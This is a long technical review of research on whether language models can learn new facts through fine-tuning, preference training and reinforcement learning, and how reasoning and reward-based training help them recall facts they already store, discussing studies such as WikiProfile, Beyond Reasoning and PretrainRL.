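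Self-distillation also worked on ordinary training data. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, standard fine-tuning left accuracy on a set of known facts 7.4 points below its peak. Self-distillation reduced the drop to 1.7 points and produced slightly better responses.

Kaplan and colleagues show that a model can learn thousands of new facts through fine-tuning and keep nearly all of the old ones, whereas in 2024 it looked as though adding facts this way would necessarily make a model less reliable about what it already knew. They also caution that some of the forgotten facts may still be in the weights, with only the model's ability to retrieve them damaged. A model still has to see a fact to learn it, and in all of these experiments the training data stated the new facts outright.

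### How much a preference label can carry

These experiments on new facts used supervised training, so applying their results to preference training is an inference. Gekhman and colleagues thought their findings might be relevant to DPO but left that for future work.

The supervised experiments are strong evidence that preference feedback will rarely add facts. Supervised training adds them slowly even though it shows the model the complete answer, and a preference label provides much less information. The experiments are weaker evidence that preference training will damage facts the model has already learned, because the damage came from learning new facts, and a model that trains on its own answers has few new facts to learn.

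A comparison has two possible results, so it can provide at most one bit of information. Suppose the missing fact is a birth date within a span of 20,000 days, or about 55 years. Identifying it takes log₂(20,000), or about 14.3 bits. One sentence stating the date supplies all of that information, while finding the date through preference feedback would take 15 comparisons, even if each one halved the remaining possibilities.

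Real comparisons are far less efficient than that. If the model is equally likely to guess any of the dates, the chance that one of two different guesses is right is one in 10,000. In nearly every pair both dates are wrong, so a rater who cares only about the correct date has no reason to prefer either.

Correctness rewards have the same problem, since a group of 64 guesses includes the right date only about 0.3% of the time. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions on which the models initially scored around 4% to 5%.

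*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates how much information a training run can provide. In its example, a model writes 32 answers to each of 10,000 math problems. At one bit per answer, that comes to 320,000 bits. If the questions had been about birth dates instead, and the model had used every bit perfectly, it could have learned roughly 22,000 dates.

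The company also found that reinforcement learning worked as well when it trained only a small add-on of about 3 million parameters as when it trained all 8 billion of the model's parameters. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store.

The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) discusses why reinforcement learning works so well despite this inefficiency. Part of the reason may be that choosing among existing behaviors takes very few bits. One bit is enough to determine whether a model checks its answers, and that choice can improve thousands of them. A birth date is useful for only a few questions, and learning one doesn't help the model learn another.

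### When the preferred answer contains the fact

Preference training can in principle add a fact, because preference data can include answers that the model didn't write. If an expert writes the preferred answer and includes the birth date, the pair contains all 14.3 bits, since the one-bit limit applies only to the label.

DPO is not well suited to this, however, because its loss depends only on how much the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's. Suppose the right date has a probability of one in a million and a wrong date has 50%. Raising the right date to one in 10,000 lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting the wrong date to 0.5%. Training can therefore lower the loss substantially while the right date remains very unlikely.

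*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about images, argues that a model can learn almost nothing through DPO from preferred answers it would hardly ever write itself. A later experiment on facts suggests that this claim is too strong.

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) used DPO during continued pretraining, which is further training on text after the original pretraining. They attribute many factual errors to common facts crowding out rare ones. If the training text mentions red shoes far more often than blue ones, a model may answer "red" when asked the color of any brand's shoes.

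Their method therefore lowers the probability of common wrong answers while teaching the right one. For each type of question, the researchers collected the model's 20 most frequent wrong answers. They paired each right answer with five of these, chosen at random, and trained on the sum of two losses:

DPO loss + λ × next-token prediction loss

The next-token loss directly rewards the model for predicting text that states the fact, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The training facts came from the same question sets as the tests, so the scores appear to measure how well the models learned facts they were given.

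| Training | Qwen3-4B, PopQA | Qwen3-4B, Wikidata | Llama3-8B, PopQA | Llama3-8B, Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 20.7% | 23.7% | 27.6% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 33.8% | 15.7% | 54.4% |
| Next-token prediction only | 30.0% | 37.4% | 13.4% | 53.2% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 64.7% |

DPO alone made both models worse on PopQA and much better on the Wikidata questions. A likely reason is that DPO helped when the right answer was already among a model's more probable answers, although the two question sets may differ in other ways. Before training, the right answer was among Qwen3-4B's 50 most probable answers for 67% of the Wikidata questions but only 32% of the PopQA questions. For Llama3-8B, the figures were 74% and 49%.

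DPO lowered the rank of many right answers, even where it raised accuracy. Qwen3-4B had the right answer among its top 50 for 67% of the Wikidata questions before DPO and 47% after. Adding next-token prediction raised the share to 79%.

In one of the study's examples, a model was asked what Yungay is the capital of and assigned a probability of about 6 in 10³³ to the correct answer, Yungay Province. The answer still ranked 29th among the candidates, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a trace of memory. The ranking could equally reflect a guess, since many provinces share a name with their capital. Either way, reinforcement learning could not reward the answer, because no realistic number of samples would include it.

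Liu and colleagues argue that models should learn facts before post-training, because they think post-training makes a model's knowledge more rigid. Their results support this only modestly. PretrainRL raised Qwen3-4B's PopQA accuracy by 24.6 points when they started from the base version and by 22.5 points when they started from the post-trained version. The method also lowered accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%.

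### Methods that add facts

The most direct way to put new facts into a model's weights is to continue pretraining on text that contains them. A single document usually isn't enough. Common facts appear on the web in many forms, but a technical manual may state each fact only once. A model trained on the manual may learn the sentence without being able to answer questions about the fact. For this reason, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes ordinary continued pretraining as ineffective on small collections of documents.

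Developers therefore have a language model rewrite the documents many times. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with seven kinds of prompts, including requests for explanations of key concepts, case studies, a discussion between two readers and a teacher's account. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rewritten texts for 200 Wikipedia passages and asked it 974 questions without showing it the passages. The model answered 58.2% correctly when trained on the five rewritten texts per passage that an earlier method used, and 70.7% when trained on 27 per passage.

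The training texts need variety as well as quantity. SEAL, a method from 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write its own training texts, rewarding it based on how well it answers questions after training on them. Tang and colleagues found that this worked well on a small scale, but that the texts became too similar as their number grew. EntiGraph, also from 2025, gets variety by listing the people, places and things in a document and writing about how they relate to each other. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on texts that EntiGraph produced from a small collection of documents, outperformed GPT-4 on questions about those documents.

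Rewriting documents takes a lot of compute, and *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute that takes less. The method replaces random tokens in the input but still trains the model to predict the original next tokens, so one document yields many different training examples.

Other researchers combine several stages of training. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can learn about invented but plausible future events. Its method, Synapse, generates synthetic data for continued pretraining and post-training, and outperformed strong baselines by more than 14%. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026), supervised training first teaches a model individual facts in a specialized field, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to connect them. The model then answered questions that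 required chains of four or five facts, though it had not practiced chains that long.

Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, and the model answers from them. This suits facts that change often, because a developer can update a document without training the model again. Tang and colleagues see retrieval as a complement to training on new documents. With retrieval, the model has to find a fact such as a birth date in the text and use it, rather than recall it from training, and feedback has a much better chance of improving that skill.

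## Finding out whether a missing fact is stored: WikiProfile

PaLM 2-S gave 170 wrong answers to some questions, but even that many can't settle whether a model has stored the right one. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues instead gave models the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and checked whether they could supply the fact. The models had probably seen this text in training. The empty shelves of the title are facts a model never stored, and the lost keys are facts it stored but can't retrieve.

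### One fact through the test

According to Wikipedia, the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in 1991. To find out whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave it the passage about the band, cut off just before the name of the club. In one version, the model had to complete the sentence. In the other, the passage ended with a question about the club, because models trained as assistants don't always continue a text in the expected way. The model had to answer immediately in both versions, since reasoning might have let it work out an answer it had not stored.

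The tested model answered each version eight times, and another model graded the answers. The tested model passed a version if more than half of its gradable answers were right. The fact counted as encoded if the model passed either version.

The researchers then took the passage away and asked four questions:

- Where did Oasis play their first gig?
- Where was Oasis's first show?
- Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?
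- Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?

The questions that ask for the band are reversed, because the article names the band before the club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four questions, again answering each one eight times. It took this test twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning first, which the researchers call thinking. They used the results to place each fact in one of five profiles.

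| Profile | Encoded? | Passes all four questions? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

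Inference without encoding covers educated guesses. A model might know that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, and guess from these facts that Oasis played there.

The WikiProfile benchmark contains 2,150 such facts. An automated pipeline drew them from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and discarded facts that were easy to guess or had several right answers. Each fact also has four multiple-choice questions, for a total of ten questions per fact. The researchers collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 models.

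### Stored facts that models do not recall

GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without reasoning, however, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. Reasoning cut these shares to 12% and 11%. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

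Larger models store more facts, but they don't necessarily retrieve a larger share of them. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while the share of facts encoded but not directly recalled rose from about 14% to 40%.

Rare facts were especially hard to recall. GPT-5 had encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 90.7% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones but only 52.9% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised these figures to 93.8% and 79.3%. The model had stored most of the rare facts, although researchers had usually blamed errors about such facts on a lack of room in the model.

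Reversed questions were also harder, a problem that earlier work named the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question whose answer is A. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83.0% of its encoded facts and both reversed questions for 74.0%. When the questions were multiple-choice, it did better on the reversed ones (90.7%) than on the direct ones (86.0%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

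The multiple-choice evidence is weaker than it looks because some reversed questions needed an extra clue to have a single answer. For example, one asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model that knows which film she directed could pick it from the options without knowing anything about the festival.

Other research also suggests that models can still recognize facts they cannot recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning on a specialized field lowered a model's accuracy on the open-ended quiz questions of TriviaQA from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady. Those benchmarks cover different facts, so this result isn't conclusive. Recognition also often fails along with recall. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), when models could not recall a fact, they also failed the matching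 recognition question 62.2% of the time.

### How much of the gap comes from the test

A model needs one success to count as having encoded a fact and four to count as knowing it. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose different thresholds because a single success in context is evidence that the fact is stored, while knowing it shouldn't depend on how someone asks. But the difference inflates the number of recall failures.

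Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six questions about a fact, with or without the passage, and the results are independent. It passes at least one of the two encoding questions 99% of the time, but all four of the others only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The test would classify about a third of the facts as stored but not recalled, even though the passage made no difference.

Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the true inflation is smaller. As a rough guide to its size, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of the facts it had encoded when all four questions were counted and 83% when only the two direct questions were, which cuts the unrecalled share from 35% to 17%. In the larger models generally, 40–50% of the facts counted as unknown failed only on the reversed questions. Someone who wants to know where Oasis first played would not notice those failures.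 But a gap of 17% is still substantial, and the direct questions test exactly the information the model could supply when it had the passage.

The researchers ran several checks of their own:

- **Pass mark.** The strongest models had still encoded nearly all the facts when the pass mark rose from 50% to 99%, so lucky completions don't explain the high encoding rates. Recall failures made up an even larger share of errors under stricter marks.
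- **Wording.** In 104 statistical tests, formal and conversational versions of the questions showed no significant difference in success rates.
- **Grading.** A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
- **Sample size.** Resampling the answers showed that eight per question were enough to estimate the share of facts passed to within about half a percentage point.
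- **Faulty questions.** The researchers reviewed 237 facts for which four strong models all failed the same question, and removed 43. Among 50 other facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three errors.

These checks make it unlikely that noise or bad grading produced the result, but none of them gives encoding and knowledge an equal number of chances. The wording check doesn't solve this problem because two phrasings can have the same success rate and still fail on different facts.

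The passage might also help a model guess. The text about Oasis mentions Manchester and 1991, which narrows down the possible clubs. Gemma 3 1B completed only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't simply reveal the answers, but a larger model knows more about Manchester and can guess better. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts and did not allow reasoning in the encoding test. A stronger check would give models similar passages about facts that became public only after their training.

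Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, had the same difficulty with a much smaller hint. They gave 16 open models only the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while random tokens lowered accuracy. Because even one token carries information, the researchers don't treat a corrected error as proof that the model had encoded the fact.

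They therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that began an answer of the same type and had been equally probable beforehand. The models continued the right one more confidently, which narrowing the options would not explain on its own. When the models reasoned without the hint, they also avoided most of the errors it had corrected, in at least some samples. These results support the view that many errors are failures of recall, but they don't show how many of WikiProfile's completions were guesses.

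Wikipedia is also close to the most favorable source the researchers could have chosen, because developers nearly always train on it and the facts came from the opening paragraphs of its articles. Calderon and colleagues wanted facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that there would be something to measure even in small models. In an August 2026 article with the same title, Calderon and Yona suggest that future gains in factual accuracy may come more from better use of what models already store than from larger models and more data. That is plausible for facts on Wikipedia. But the 95–98% figure is weak evidence about facts from a company's internal manuals, a local newspaper or events after training, which models may well not have stored.

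### Correct answers that never appear

WikiProfile infers what a model has stored from its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at the internal states of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it had not appeared. They then measured the model's knowledge as

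pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of calling it true when asked. The internal score comes from a probe trained on other questions. If the probe ranks the answers better than every external score does, the model has what the researchers call hidden knowledge.

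One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and in 1,000 attempts it never wrote the full answer, "Volvo Buses". The example lists two correct and four wrong answers, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them got three pairs right, asking the model whether each answer was true got five right, and the probe got all eight right.

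On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so models differ widely in how much of their knowledge they fail to express. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples.

This supports the main claim of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with different evidence, since nobody gave these models a helpful passage. But the probe received the correct answer and only had to rank it, which is closer to recognition than to recall. It might sometimes rank the right answer first by luck or because that answer sounds plausible. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may reflect ordinary recall failure, and that the right context would bring it out without access to the model's internals.

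For training, the correct answers missing from the samples matter more than the average gap. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it can't reward a correct answer that the model doesn't sample.

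### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Reasoning can help a model recall some of these answers. Why it helps with a question like where a band first played is less obvious than why it helps with algebra. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions, most of which required only a single fact.

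Reasoning raised pass@k at every number of samples, often by more when there were many samples. On one set of questions, it nearly doubled the share that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once. If reasoning had only made fairly common answers more common, its advantage should have shrunk with more samples. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so the gains probably came from better recall rather than from breaking problems into parts.

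Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler carried no information, but accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. Beyond a certain length, more filler stopped helping or did harm, and it never matched real reasoning across the full range of samples.

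The content of the reasoning also helps. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model its own list with the tenth king removed. It still answered correctly, but it failed when they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead. The researchers call this effect factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve.

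Factual priming can also mislead a model, because the related facts may be false. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact the model mentioned along the way was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was wrong. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce more false facts as well as more wrong answers. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, the gap narrowed but remained.

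WikiProfile suggests that a model may need training to benefit fully from reasoning. In models trained to reason, reasoning made right answers more available and more consistent. The larger Gemma 3 models, when only prompted to reason step by step, more often got at least one of eight answers right but were less often right nearly every time. This looks more like wider guessing than better recall. The models also differ in size and in other parts of their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that, by default, even reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they can, and that rewarding correct answers can improve their recall.

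### Why a 2023 study blamed recall so rarely

An earlier study of ChatGPT reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where factual errors come from. In *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 200 questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. The model got 70 wrong, and the researchers attributed 46 of these errors to missing or incorrect facts. Of those 46, they attributed 40 to facts the model had not memorized and only 6 to failed recall.

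To separate the two, they asked GPT-3.5 a simple question about the necessary fact, then repeated the original question in the same conversation. If the model then answered correctly, they counted the original error as a recall failure. In one example, the original question was what event ended the period in which Chang Ucchin was born in Korea. GPT-3.5 first responded with a request for more information. After answering a question about Chang's date of birth, it correctly named the end of World War II, which ended Japanese rule. This example is doubtful, though, because GPT-3.5 gave 1891 as the birth year, before Japanese rule began in 1910.

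The main difference is what counted as stored. Zheng and colleagues defined a memorized fact as one that some suitable prompt can bring out, but they tested for it with a simple question. WikiProfile uses such questions to test recall and the original passage to test storage. If GPT-3.5 had stored a fact but could not produce it when asked directly, Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study would have counted it as never memorized, while WikiProfile could have counted it as a recall failure.

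Another experiment in the 2023 study is weak evidence that there were more than six such cases. Adding background sentences about the people and things in a question, but not the facts needed to answer it, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 58% to 64.6% on a larger set of similar questions. Random sentences from the same articles lowered it to 55%. The background may have helped the model recall facts, but it may instead have helped the model understand the question or guess.

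GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than the best models in WikiProfile and had probably stored fewer facts. Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 13% of the facts that it neither recalled nor inferred, even with reasoning, which is the same share as 6 out of 46. For GPT-5, the share was 75%. The rate of recall failures could therefore have been low in 2023 and high in 2026, but the two tests are too different to show how much of the change comes from the models.

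## Rewarding correct answers to recover stored facts

If a model has stored a fact but can't recall it, feedback might correct the error without supplying the fact. The most direct test of this is *Beyond Reasoning*. Researchers rewarded three open models for correct answers to some questions, then tested them on questions about other facts.

The models were the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They were prompted to give one short answer, with no reasoning. Each model wrote five answers to each training question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer in meaning and 0 if it did not. GRPO then made the rewarded answers more likely. The models being trained never saw the reference answers.

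The main dataset was Natural Questions (NQ), which consists of real Google searches. The models trained on 10,000 of these questions, going through the set eight times. To keep training facts out of the test, the researchers searched for training questions worded similarly to each test question, then had Qwen2.5-72B check whether both asked for the same attribute of the same subject. They removed the 310 matches from the 3,610 test questions.

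### Results by training method

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on the reference answers. DPO trained it to prefer the reference answer over its most frequent wrong answer. In rejection fine-tuning, the model wrote five answers to each question and trained on one correct answer, if there was one. It then repeated the process with its updated weights for up to 15 rounds.

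| Training | Llama, NQ | OLMo, NQ | Qwen, NQ | Llama, PopQA | Llama, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

On Natural Questions (NQ), reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points, while direct preference optimization (DPO) never raised it by more than 2. Larger models also improved, with Qwen2.5-72B going from 34.6% to 49.6%. Before reinforcement learning, taking the most common of 32 answers from the model helped only slightly, so the right answer was often not the most common one.

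Comparisons might still improve recall despite DPO's poor result. The pairs were fixed, and the preferred answer came from an answer key, so it was often one the model would hardly ever have written. As the PretrainRL experiments showed, DPO can lower its loss by making the wrong answer less likely while the right one stays improbable. A fairer test of preference feedback would compare answers the current model had just written, but the researchers didn't run one.

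They credit reinforcement learning's success to two features, training on fresh answers and learning from wrong ones. The evidence for fresh answers is stronger. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs*, which has since been revised, Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on 731 questions about very rare facts, whose subject and answer never appeared near each other in Dolma, a public collection of training text. They then tested the model on 208 questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. Before training, the model had answered each of these wrong three times.

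Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the test from 0% to 1.0%, and training on a fixed set of the model's own correct answers raised it to 2.4%. Rejection fine-tuning with repeated sampling reached 9.6% and GRPO reached 10.1%. When GRPO reused old answers instead of sampling new ones, it reached only 3.4%.

Learning from wrong answers added little or nothing in this experiment, although 208 test questions may be too few to detect a difference of several points. In *Beyond Reasoning*, rejection fine-tuning scored 7 to 12 points lower than reinforcement learning on NQ, and Llama's accuracy collapsed after an early peak. Wrong answers may therefore help mainly by keeping training stable.

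### Where rewards run out

None of the methods made a real difference on SimpleQA. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of rewards, but a low average score alone would not cause that shortage. If every question had a 4% chance of a correct answer, 18% of the groups of five answers would contain at least one correct answer. More likely, the models knew a few of the facts well and almost never produced the others. Most groups would then be entirely correct or entirely wrong, and such groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

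A shortage of rewards only partly explains the small gains on SimpleQA. Models trained on NQ, TriviaQA or PopQA received plenty of rewards and generally improved on the other two datasets, but they still made little progress on SimpleQA. They had probably never stored many of the facts needed for SimpleQA, or had stored them too weakly for better recall to help.

There is also no fixed success rate below which rewards stop working. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models trained on a puzzle game. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but after the key fails twice, it is better to try another tool. The researchers varied how rarely players made this switch in the training data.

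They then calculated how many groups of attempts in a whole training run would contain at least one successful switch. One run in ten learned to switch with about 10 such groups, half with 35, and nine in ten with 80. When the games showed the switch in only one of 232 decisions, no run learned it with the normal amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. For the same total number of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones, because a second success in a group adds little.

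These thresholds come from models with at most 85 million parameters, so they don't apply directly to factual questions. But in the same experiment, a run that learned to switch usually did so for all nine obstacles in the test, and one run learned to switch for an obstacle where it had never tried the alternative. A better way of recalling facts might generalize similarly.

### Which errors the training repaired

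*Beyond Reasoning* examined which errors reinforcement learning fixed by taking the NQ test questions each model had gotten wrong and sampling 128 answers to each from the model before this training. Training fixed about 52% of the errors when the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times, and about 84% when it appeared at least 65 times. (A right answer can be common and still lose to a wrong one if it is spread over several phrasings and the wrong answer has only one.) Even when the right answer never appeared, training fixed 6% to 13% of the errors.

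Most errors remained after training. Llama's gain on NQ equaled 23% of the questions it had previously gotten wrong, and it still failed on more than half of the test.

The pass@k curves suggest that training mostly promoted answers the models could already produce. With one or two attempts, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts each, the two did almost equally well. Reasoning has a different effect, since its advantage in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues did not shrink with more attempts.

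The researchers also trained separate models on equal-sized sets of easy, medium and hard questions, sorted by how often the right answer had appeared in 128 samples.

| Appearances of the right answer in 128 samples | Share of the full gain from training on these questions alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

Training on the hard and medium questions together gave the full gain. The hard questions made up about 18% of the original training data, and the usual filtering by difficulty would have removed them all.

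Questions with no right answers in 128 attempts can be so useful because the model may still have a small chance of answering them correctly. An answer with a 0.5% chance is missing from 128 samples more than half of the time. Over eight passes with five attempts each, the model would write it at least once for 18% of such questions. With 1,800 questions, it would be rewarded on about 330, even if recall never improved. In practice, the average reward on the hard questions rose steadily during training.

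Some of that rise may come from learning new facts. If a model guesses a birthplace correctly by luck, the reward makes it more likely to give that answer on the next pass, so it has effectively learned the fact. This can't explain the improvement on the test, which covered other facts.

### Recall, guessing or better formatting

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning helps models recall facts they already store rather than adding new ones. The claim that it doesn't add facts is well supported, because the training questions didn't ask for the facts in the test. It is less certain that the models recalled the test answers. They may also have become better at guessing, or at writing right answers in a form the judge accepted.

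The pass@k curves can't rule out guessing. A model that picks at random from 50 plausible answers on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. The untrained models' high scores at 256 attempts therefore overstate how much they had stored. The repaired errors with no right answers in 128 samples are ambiguous too, since the models may have stored those facts or guessed them after training. Giving the untrained models the passage test from WikiProfile would help distinguish stored facts from guesses.

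The filtering of the test questions also left some room for better guessing. A test question could share an answer with a training question if the two asked about different things. For example, a model could be trained on who created Hermione Granger and tested on who wrote the Harry Potter series. Training might just make the model more likely to answer "J.K. Rowling" to any question.

Supervised fine-tuning showed the models the same answers, so it helps test whether the gain from reinforcement learning came from learning which answers are popular. It raised NQ accuracy by at most 2.6 points, so popular answers probably explain little of the gain there. On PopQA, however, it achieved 73% to 96% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Many PopQA answers are things like genres, occupations or sports, where knowing the common answers helps a lot.

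The experiment by Zhang and colleagues rules out more kinds of guessing. Their training questions asked only about genres, directors, screenwriters, producers and authors. The test asked about other attributes, such as composers, capitals and fathers, so learning the common answers to the training questions would not have helped. Still, 10.1% of the test is only 21 questions. Also, any response that contained the right answer earned the reward, so the model could have earned it by listing several candidates.

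Better formatting probably explains part of the gain in *Beyond Reasoning*. When people regraded 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, they accepted 56 of the first set and 64 of the second. The original grader, Qwen2.5-72B, had accepted 45 and 59. It never accepted an answer that people rejected, so the models were not being rewarded for wrong answers. But it rejected 11 right answers before training and only 5 afterward, and that difference accounts for 6 of the 14 points of apparent improvement. The samples are small, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

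Another experiment suggests that formatting isn't the main cause. The researchers replaced the judge with a reward for matching the reference answer exactly, which should teach the expected format most directly. NQ accuracy rose by only 1 to 4 points. This isn't conclusive, because exact matches may have been too rare for the models to learn much from them.

Ma and Hewitt measured the effect of formatting more directly in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. Exact matches rose by 27.1 points, from 36.5% to 63.6%. When another model first extracted the answer from each response, so that extra words did not make a correct answer count as wrong, accuracy rose by 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%. Roughly 17 of the 27 points therefore came from cleaner answers. Accuracy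 with extraction also rose by 4.2 points on NQ, which was not part of the training, and by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points on SimpleQA.

### How practice on some facts can help with others

These gains require that a model can get better at recalling facts it hasn't practiced. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) showed that this is possible with supervised training on the capitals of invented countries. One copy of a small model, Pythia-410M, first learned 1,000 capitals from plain sentences like "The capital of A is B." Another copy learned them in five formats, including questions and dialogue. Both then learned 1,000 new capitals from plain sentences only.

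Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for nearly all the new countries. With the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy got 0% right and the second got 97.7%. Practice with other formats raised accuracy to 63.9% even when the capitals in it were wrong. The model had learned a way of retrieving facts that did not depend on the facts it practiced with.

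Retrieval can also improve after a model has learned the facts. Jang and colleagues added the same direction to the first copy's internal state just before each answer, and its accuracy on the unfamiliar prompt rose from 0% to 92.1%. The direction contained no information about any particular capital, yet adding it let the model recall hundreds of them. Reinforcement learning might make a similar change to a model's weights, but they did not test that.

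Some kinds of practice don't carry over to other datasets, though. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the *Beyond Reasoning* method as a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and put up to ten related facts in each prompt. Accuracy rose from 32.7% to 35.3% on HotpotQA but went from 28.7% to 28.5% on NQ. Prompting the untrained model to recite what it knew before answering raised its NQ accuracy to 34.8%. The prompts and training questions were very different from the original ones, so this doesn't contradict the original result, but it suggests that the method needs practice on questions that a model must answer from memory.

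### Reaching a fact through a hierarchy

Some facts belong to a hierarchy, and a model can find them by working down from a broad category. Zhang and colleagues studied this with medical codes. In one classification, code 57.95 stands for replacing a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3, which answered immediately, chose an eye procedure. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, placed the code among bladder procedures and then eliminated the other options.

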